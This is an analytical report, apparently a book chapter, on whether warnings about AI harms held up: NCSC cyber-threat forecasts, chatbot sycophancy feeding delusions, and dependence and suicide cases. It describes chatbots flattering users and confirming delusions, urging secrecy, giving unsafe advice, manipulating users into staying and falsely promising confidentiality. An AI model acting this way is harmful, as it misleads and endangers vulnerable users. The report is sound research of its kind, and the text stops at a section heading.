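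The sceptics of 2024 and 2025 were mostly right about the attacks they examined, but their evidence could not show what better tools would do. Even a warning that specified how capable a model would need to be might have missed part of the explanation. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that many attackers use older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. These models became dangerous when people combined them with good software to direct them.

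But anyone whose prediction has failed can say, as Hardell's group did about brain tumours, that the harm needs more time to appear. So someone who warns that a harm will come "when models are good enough" needs to say how good. To make the warning testable, they could predict that attacks will rise within a year after a cheap AI tool can first break into an unpatched system (one without the latest security fixes) without human help. Researchers could then test new tools in a laboratory and know when to start watching for the harm.

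The forecasts below come from two NCSC reports, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). The forecasts can be tested because they include dates and use the British government's standard terms for probability. "Almost certain" means at least 95 percent, and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent.

| Forecast | Likelihood | Period | Outcome by December 2026 |
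|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the number and impact of attacks | Almost certain | January 2024 to January 2026 | AI-assisted attacks occurred, but the NCSC dated the marked rise to September 2026 |
| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely | Before 2025 | Fits what Microsoft and OpenAI reported in early 2024 |
| AI will increase attacks on unpatched systems | Almost certain | By 2027 | Fits the attacks reported in November 2026 |
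| Attackers will fully automate advanced attacks | Unlikely | To 2027 | Still open |

The third forecast was the most useful because, more than a year before the rise in attacks, it identified what organisations should fix. In November 2026 the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses was new. Martin's later report, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), quotes the agency as saying the tools gave attackers "no new capability". The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

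The warning that language models would help cyberattackers has therefore proved right. The size of the harm is much less certain, because the NCSC published no count of the attacks and some of the attackers would probably have broken in without language models.

The models are still becoming more capable. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 1 December 2026 that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC also predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, a prediction that can be checked at the end of 2028.

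## 2023 to 2026: psychiatrists' warning that chatbots could feed delusions

In August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. He raised the danger in an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. DeepMind's 2021 list of 21 risks had not included delusions.

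### The editorial of 2023

Weizenbaum had written in 1976 of delusional thinking in "quite normal people". Østergaard's narrower warning concerned people who were already vulnerable, whom he later described as having a psychotic or bipolar disorder, or severe mental illness in the family.

He gave two main reasons for concern. The first was that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, although the user knows it is a machine, and he thought this contradiction could feed delusions. The second was that hardly anyone understands how a chatbot produces its answers. Psychology Today's *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025) quotes his remark that its inner workings "leave ample room for speculation".

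Østergaard then imagined what patients might say. One believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. Another finds a secret personal message in its choice of words. A third stays up all night with the chatbot, works out a plan to save the planet from carbon emissions and emails it to Al Gore.

He invented these examples because he had no real cases. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as saying that the warning began as a "gut feeling" after he tried chatbots himself. He also knew from his profession how delusions develop. He named the harm, the victims and a way it could happen, but did not say how large the harm would be or when it would occur.

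### The explanation changed in 2025

Østergaard wrote a second editorial on the subject in August 2025. Users, relatives and journalists had been writing to him about real cases. Monthly views of the first editorial had jumped from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June, soon after OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering update to its GPT-4o model. He now gave sycophancy as his main explanation. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* quotes him describing chatbots as "belief-confirmers" that reinforce false beliefs while users are cut off from other people who could correct them.

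Østergaard's first editorial, in 2023, warned mainly about the realism and mystery of chatbots. The passages in Psychology Today are about these two mechanisms, and a 2026 review, *The Parallel Consultation*, attributes the same two to him. Chatbots' agreement with users was at most a secondary point, though it is easy to read that explanation back into the editorial. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, writes that Østergaard had already warned in 2023 about chatbots that confirm far-fetched ideas.

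Dolan also reports that Østergaard linked sycophancy to a theory of psychosis in which people give too much weight to evidence that confirms their beliefs. An invented example shows why agreement from a chatbot is so misleading. A man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. He treats the chatbot as a sensible friend, who would agree with him 90 percent of the time if he were right and 30 percent of the time if he were wrong. Each agreement should then triple the odds:

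odds after three agreements = (1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, or a 75 percent chance

Suppose the chatbot in fact agrees with 95 percent of true suspicions and 90 percent of false ones. Three agreements should then raise the chance that the man's suspicion is true from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. His arithmetic is sound, but he overestimates how strongly the chatbot's agreement supports his suspicion.

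Users can't rely on a chatbot to correct a delusion, even if they ask it repeatedly whether the belief is true. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old from Toronto with no psychiatric history, came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and the chatbot reassured him more than 50 times, according to *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”* by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues.

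### How training on approval produces agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer. In the usual method, a chatbot writes two replies to the same message and a person picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that the second program scores highly.

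Nobody has to intend any flattery. If people are even slightly more likely to pick a reply that agrees with them, the training can magnify that preference. In an idealised version of the method:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (share preferring agreement / share preferring disagreement)ᵏ

The number k is larger the harder the training pushes for approval. Suppose that 55 percent of people prefer the agreeable reply, that the chatbot originally agrees half the time (odds of 1) and that k is 10. The new odds are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, so the chatbot now agrees 88 percent of the time. (These figures are also invented.)

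AI researchers had measured sycophancy before Østergaard's first editorial. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, described tests in which a user gave some personal details and then asked a question about politics, philosophy or AI research. The largest models tended to give the answer that such a person would like, even before any training on human ratings, and that training did not remove the tendency. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading chatbots. They also found, in a collection of human ratings, that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

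In 2023, Østergaard knew who was at risk, but he had not singled out constant agreement, the chatbot habit that now looks most dangerous to them. The AI researchers had measured this habit, but with opinions and factual questions, where the worst outcome was a biased or wrong answer. If one of them had asked a psychiatrist what constant agreement would do to someone developing a delusion, they could have recognized the danger more than two years before the 2025 editorial.

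### How chatbots reply to psychotic messages

Researchers have since tested whether chatbots agree with delusions as well as with political opinions. In JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues sent messages containing psychotic symptoms, along with ordinary messages for comparison, to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version produced them. All three versions often gave replies that were inappropriate or only partly appropriate. GPT-5, the newest, did better than the free version that most people used.

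The most widely repeated result was the ratio in the title of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The ratio describes the chatbot's replies, not users' risk of becoming ill.

A test with single messages may also miss the most dangerous conversations, which can run to thousands of messages. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes another experiment, in which simulated users expressed gradually stronger delusions. The chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that the users only hinted at. This matters because someone at the start of an illness may ask a question that sounds merely curious.

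These experiments are good evidence that chatbots confirm delusional ideas, but they involved no patients, so they don't show whether the confirmation makes people more ill. Researchers have turned to hospital records to study that.

### The Danish records

Østergaard helped test his own warning. He and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients whom psychiatric services in central Denmark had treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. Of more than ten million notes, 181 contained one of these terms, and they concerned 126 patients.

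The two colleagues read the notes independently, settled their disagreements, and judged that chatbots may have harmed 38 patients. The most common problem was worsened delusions, with 11 patients (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five patients fed their eating disorders by using chatbots to count calories. But 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

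The readers counted a case if the note was compatible with harm, which is a low bar, and they could not tell how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. But staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search must have missed many users. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "only the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He is probably right that other patients came to harm unnoticed, but the search must also have missed many who used chatbots without trouble. The study therefore cannot show what share of patients who use chatbots get worse.

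### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients with delusions involving AI, so they too searched their records. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in October 2026. They classed 28 people as having "AI psychosis", out of 215,712 who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They used the term, which is not a formal diagnosis, for psychosis linked with chatbot use.

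The method was stricter than the Danish one in some respects. According to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and found 73 relevant patients, including the 28 with AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no record in their notes of talking to a chatbot.

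The raters also classified the chatbot's part in each case using four roles. Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) explains them in an interview with the psychiatrist John Torous, who helped devise them. A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, and an amplifier if it worsens existing symptoms. It is a co-author if it helps develop a story that leads the user to take risks, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

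*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases (64 percent) and an object in six (21 percent). If each patient had only one label, the chatbot played one of the other two roles, which include triggering new symptoms, in at most four patients.

Yet 61 percent of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 percent of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Since 17 of the 28 were in a first episode and 18 had an illness rated as amplified, at least seven must have been in both groups. The raters thought that these patients' first episode had already begun when the chatbot made it worse, so the high share of first episodes does not by itself show that chatbots were making healthy people ill.

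Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks that people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about their strange new experiences. Age might also explain part of the pattern, because patients in their first episode may use chatbots more than older patients do. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for a first episode, used AI for mental health advice.

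The study covered only one medical centre, and nobody has validated its rating system clinically. It also relied on what clinicians wrote down. Of the 45 patients with psychosis and recorded AI use, 28 (62 percent) seemed to have come to harm, but that share may be too high because clinicians are more likely to mention a chatbot when it worries them.

### Why the published rates differ

Bergson's figures give a rate of 28 / 215,712, or 0.013 percent. That is about one patient in 7,700. OpenAI published a higher figure in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The company's chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*,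 points out. Together the two figures imply:

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

The studies counted different things, so comparing their figures does not show that hospitals see only a small part of a huge problem, or that OpenAI's users are five times as likely as psychiatric patients to suffer from AI psychosis.

| | What they counted | Among whom | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
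| Danish records | Delusions that a chatbot possibly worsened | Psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 0.020% |
| Vanderbilt | Psychosis linked with chatbot use | People receiving mental health care | December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages | ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% |

The most important difference is that OpenAI did not estimate how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and mentions a delusion while asking for a recipe could be among the 560,000. If three in every thousand of ChatGPT's 800 million users had a psychotic illness (a round figure for illustration), that would be 2.4 million people, even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

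OpenAI's count also depends on how well it recognises symptoms in messages, and the company says such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. If, hypothetically, 0.02 percent of users were in an emergency and the company detected them all, it would count 160,000 people. If it also wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of users, perhaps because some were writing fiction, it would add 400,000. The total would again be 560,000, but more than two-thirds of those people would have been flagged wrongly.

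The hospital figures have the opposite weakness, because they omit anyone who never sought treatment or never mentioned a chatbot. Their denominator is also all patients, including those who never used a chatbot and those treated for other problems such as anxiety. A useful rate would show how many chatbot users with a known risk of psychosis get worse, compared with similar people who don't use chatbots. None of the three figures comes from such a comparison.

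### A man with no psychiatric history

In August 2026 Østergaard and another psychiatrist described a Danish man in his twenties whom the second psychiatrist had treated. Neither the man nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he did not use drugs. He was finishing his master's thesis while close relatives were seriously ill. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, then uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked it for a psychological assessment.

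The answers impressed him, and he began writing to the chatbot intensively. Over about four weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT praised his ideas, connected them with world events and urged him to hide them from people who did not understand him. He wrote to several politicians, much as Østergaard's imagined patient had emailed Al Gore. His family took him to hospital, where doctors eventually diagnosed mania (abnormally high mood and energy) with delusions. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

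The psychiatrists had the full log of his conversations, which most press reports and hospital notes lack. In it, the chatbot repeatedly confirmed his delusions. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, so lost sleep, a common trigger of mania, is an unlikely explanation.

Nobody can tell from the log whether he would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Mania often begins in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no family history of it, and he was under severe stress. He also improved in hospital even though he kept writing to the chatbot and it kept confirming his ideas. Østergaard, like Hardell with brain tumours, was judging evidence for his own warning. The case is a strong reason to investigate whether chatbots can trigger a first episode, but one such patient among hundreds of millions of users could be a coincidence.

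Other published cases are less clear. American psychiatrists described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She recovered, started using the chatbot again and relapsed three months later. Venning would have counted a relapse like this as evidence of a drug reaction, but she had slept too little before both episodes and was taking a stimulant before the first. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who became ill after taking several drugs. The chatbot then presented his symptoms as a spiritual awakening.

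### Could something else explain the cases?

Growth in chatbot use could explain most or all of the rise in cases, without any change in how the models behaved. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and 800 million weekly users by October 2025. At Vanderbilt, four of the 28 patients came to the clinicians' attention in the 17 months before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and 24 in the 23 months after, more than four times as many per month. The researchers point out that GPT-4o was known for its sycophancy, but some patients may have been using a different chatbot, because "ChatGPT" was the matched search term for only 15 of the 28.

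Doctors have also been paying closer attention. Østergaard himself says that part of the increase in Danish notes is probably due to greater awareness among staff. Cases can be missed when staff don't ask. The man with mania mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but nobody asked him more about it. His psychiatrist learned what had happened only because the man read a newspaper article on chatbots and delusions about six months after leaving hospital and contacted the journalist. Closer attention can make a constant problem look like a growing one, but it also uncovers real cases that doctors had overlooked.

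These patients might have become ill anyway, and that is the hardest alternative to rule out. Torous describes someone developing schizophrenia who starts to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and who would probably still develop schizophrenia without the chatbot. Patients used to have delusions about radio and television, and nobody concluded that broadcasts cause psychosis. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use support his point, because people can evidently have such delusions without talking to a chatbot.

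Torous acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with television. A television cannot reply to a viewer who thinks it is talking to him, but a chatbot can agree with a user who thinks it has chosen him for a mission. So the argument works well for delusions about chatbots, but less well for delusions that a chatbot helped to build.

If chatbots were causing many new illnesses, the total number of first episodes should rise, just as brain tumours should have increased if phones caused them. Suppose a tenth of young adults used chatbots intensively and this doubled their risk:

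expected rise in first episodes = 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 10 percent

A country with good health records could detect that, but none of these studies looked for it. Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it had not come by April 2026. The Vanderbilt clinicians did notice more delusions involving AI. He and they could both be right if chatbots have affected the content or severity of patients' delusions without creating many new patients.

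### Worsened delusions

The warning was partly right about people who are already ill or becoming ill. *The Parallel Consultation* argues that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and no study has yet compared similar patients with and without chatbots. But chatbots have confirmed delusions in controlled tests and in logged conversations with real patients, and clinicians in two countries have judged that patients got worse. Weeks of such encouragement have probably strengthened some delusions. Jutla and colleagues add that even a small increase in conviction can matter, because a delusion may be reversible while the person still partly doubts it but is very hard to shift once they are completely convinced.

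Østergaard was right about who would be harmed, but his first explanation fits only some of the cases. A realistic and mysterious machine could well become the object of a delusion, as it did for six of the Vanderbilt patients. The 18 whose existing symptoms got worse fit his 2025 explanation, sycophancy, better. Sycophancy may not be a full explanation either. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesize that it combines with two other chatbot behaviors, copying the user's language and tailoring content to the user. Torous points out that many affected users also stay up all night and withdraw from other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. Making a chatbot disagree more often would do little for a user whose main problem was lack of sleep.

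### New illness in healthy people

Nobody yet knows whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic. The Danish man's is the strongest case so far, and Vanderbilt had at most four possible cases among 215,712 patients, or about one in 54,000. Torous considers it possible but very rare. If it never happens, Weizenbaum's claim about "quite normal people" would be wrong, but Østergaard's 2023 warning would still hold, because he was writing about people already prone to psychosis.

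The word "prone" makes the question difficult to settle. Jutla and colleagues argue that people in press reports who had no psychiatric history may have had an unrecognised vulnerability. That is often plausible, but it could be said of anyone who becomes psychotic, so no case could disprove it. Researchers would need to assess people's risk first, from family history and early symptoms, and then follow chatbot users and non-users to see who becomes ill.

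## 2011 to 2026: warnings about dependence on chatbots and suicide

Few people develop psychosis, but most are lonely at some point, so a chatbot that made loneliness worse could harm far more people than one that reinforced delusions. Sherry Turkle gave the best-known early warning about this in her 2011 book *Alone Together*, when few people had tried a chatbot good enough to confide in.

### Turkle and machine companions

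Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who had taught alongside Weizenbaum, had spent years watching children and nursing-home residents with robots that seemed to care about them. One was Paro, a robot seal that responds to stroking. In the book, a 72-year-old woman strokes and comforts the seal after her son has broken off contact with her. Turkle was troubled that the woman was confiding in something that could not understand her.

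She thought that such machines might offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". In her view, people would first accept a machine because nobody was available, then come to prefer it and lose patience with friends who had needs of their own.

Turkle had trained as a clinical psychologist, but she based this warning on interviews and observation, not on patients. She had no comparison group and didn't say when the harm would occur or how large it would be. She did explain how it would happen, and researchers can test that explanation by checking whether time with a machine changes what people want from one another.

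### Tessa and a death in Belgium

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it would close its telephone helpline but continue to offer a chatbot called Tessa. The helpline's staff, who knew the callers but were also about to lose their jobs, warned that a chatbot could not replace human empathy.

Tessa failed in a different way. In May, Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, asked it for help and got weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. She published the replies. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried the chatbot and got similar advice. The charity withdrew Tessa almost immediately.

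In a randomised trial of about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, Tessa had slightly reduced their worries about weight and shape. But that version could give only replies that people had written in advance. The company that ran it later added generative AI, and the psychologist who had led the chatbot's design said her team had not known. The trial was sound, but Maxwell used a different product from the one it had tested.

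Two months earlier, the Belgian newspaper La Libre had reported the first death publicly linked to a chatbot. A man in his thirties, already very anxious about climate change, had killed himself after about six weeks of intense conversation with Eliza, a character on the Chai app. His widow showed the newspaper the conversations and said he would still be alive without them. A group of Belgian academics, including lawyers and philosophers, then warned in an open letter that chatbots could emotionally manipulate even people who knew they were talking to a machine. Their evidence was this one case and a general argument about how people respond to human-like language.

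### Psychologists go to the regulator

In February 2025 Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, warned a panel of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about chatbots that posed as therapists. He said they could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others because they reinforced users' thinking instead of challenging it. In 2021 DeepMind's researchers had imagined a chatbot that claimed to be a qualified therapist, and by 2025 Evans could cite real examples.

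Evans spoke for clinicians, but his main examples came from two families' lawsuits against Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that the World Health Organization has also issued a warning and that several American states have restricted the use of AI for mental health.

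### What the families allege

One of those lawsuits concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself. In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings.

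Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, negligence and a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI denies causing his death. It replied in court that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

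Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give a dangerous reply another time. A court can read the logs to establish what ChatGPT wrote, but would find it much harder to determine what Adam would have done without it.

Other families have since sued. A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026), and the number had reached 33 by December (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the newer plaintiffs, the father of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).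 Eight American states also sued OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). A growing number of lawsuits does not show that deaths are becoming more common, because publicity about the first cases leads other families to look for a lawyer.

### Character.AI's ban on minors and its sale

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the service running. It will receive adult users' chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to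 under-18s. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI's bankruptcy sale shows why DeepMind's researchers had worried about users confiding in chatbots, though the bankruptcy is not evidence that the product harmed anyone. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, cites a court notice from the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. It describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me".

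### Unsafe replies

Clinicians can test, before anyone is harmed, whether chatbots give unsafe replies. In a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND, 13 clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions about suicide, and the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions the clinicians rated most dangerous, but they handled questions of intermediate risk inconsistently.

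Single questions are also an easier test of a chatbot's safeguards than long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This matters because people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours.

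By its own measure, OpenAI has made progress, but its model still sometimes falls short. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company judged that an October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

The warning about unsafe replies proved right. Nobody outside the companies knows how often such replies occur in ordinary use, and the tests were designed to be hard. But a company does not need to know that rate, or have proof that a reply has caused a death, before correcting a dangerous one.

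### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

OpenAI and MIT ran the first large trial on this question, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely, dependent and sociable they were at the start.

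That doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, though the press often treated it as proof. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, not the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chosen to talk for longer. Loneliness fell slightly on average during the month, but this doesn't show that chatbots helped, because everyone in the trial used one, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the change.

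The effects of the assigned topics are better evidence. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) reports that after 28 days of personal conversations, people's preference for seeking support from other people had fallen by 10.3 percent, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6 percent. Turkle predicted this shift, though these figures are for stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to.

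A smaller trial did include people who used no chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked every day to Replika, a companion chatbot, while others played word games. After 21 days, the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

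### Turning friendliness up and down

The best evidence on dependence comes from a British experiment that varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered an AI model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five versions and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

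At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points) and were keener to seek AI companionship in future (also by about 6). For 23 percent of all participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, a pattern that the researchers regard as a possible early sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one:

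extra cases = 1 / 23 ≈ 4 people in every 100

If the warm chatbot also discusses personal matters, the estimate is one in 11. These people showed a statistical pattern over four weeks and were not diagnosed with addiction.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health. The estimated difference was zero, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a tiny average effect over a month. People who discussed personal problems ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. The researchers suspect that the conversations took up time that could have been better spent, rather than doing direct harm.

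People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, because the warmest version put them off. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming warmer, and that the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from neutral to the warmth that produced the most attachment. Warmth is most appealing in single conversations, so training on people's reactions to those conversations could make chatbots more habit-forming, just as it can make them more agreeable.

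Some companion chatbots also press users to stay. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them and made love conditional on attention, behavior that would seem manipulative in a human friend.

### A year with Character.AI

Four weeks is a short time in which to lose the habit of friendship. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with other people had lower wellbeing. In standard deviations, the link through time with other people is the product of the two steps:

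−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is about a tenth of what researchers usually call a small effect. The study measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so it can't show whether using the chatbot led people to spend less time with others or the other way around. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out, and they may have fared differently from those who stayed.

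Limited evidence suggests that teenagers' distress comes before their dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

The warning about dependence proved partly right. Some people become attached to chatbots, and the British trial shows that a chatbot's design can strengthen the attachment. Turkle's larger fear, that machines would displace human relationships and leave people worse off, has only weak support so far. Her fear concerned habits that form over many years, and no trial has lasted longer than a few weeks.

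### People who say a chatbot helped them

Many users describe chatbots as a comfort. One person quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) had nobody to talk to and called Character.AI "the only social interaction I get on a daily basis". That would worry Turkle, but for this user the alternative may have been no conversation.

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the chatbot Replika. Thirty volunteered that the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide or attempting it, and others may have had the same experience without reporting it. But the survey could include only living people who still used Replika, and it had no comparison group.

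Those 30 statements are the same kind of evidence as the Belgian widow's. She believed her husband would have lived without the chatbot, and some of the students believed they would have died without theirs. They all knew the circumstances far better than any researcher, but none of them could observe what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who accepts the widow's account should therefore take the students' accounts just as seriously, and vice versa.

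Therapy chatbots have better evidence. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that they had built for treatment. It included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, people with depression who used Therabot had improved by 6.1 points on a standard 27-point scale, compared with 2.6 points for those on a waiting list:

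benefit = 6.1 − 2.6 = 3.5 points

Headlines reported that symptoms had fallen by half, but that figure included the whole 6.1 points, some of which would have happened without the chatbot. The remaining benefit is large for such a short treatment. Part of it may come from expectation, because people on a waiting list know they are not being treated. Staff read the conversations and stepped in when a reply was unsafe or a participant was at risk, which doesn't usually happen when someone confides in an ordinary chatbot. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that clinical chatbots have reduced depression and distress but that their long-term effects remain uncertain.

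General-purpose chatbots seem to help less in a crisis. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, questioned 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German hospital, 245 of whom had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Those 245 generally rated the experience positively, but of the 121 who had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, 82 found it unhelpful and 39 found it helpful. The patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, and the survey would have missed people whom a chatbot had helped enough to avoid treatment.

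### Why nobody can calculate a death rate

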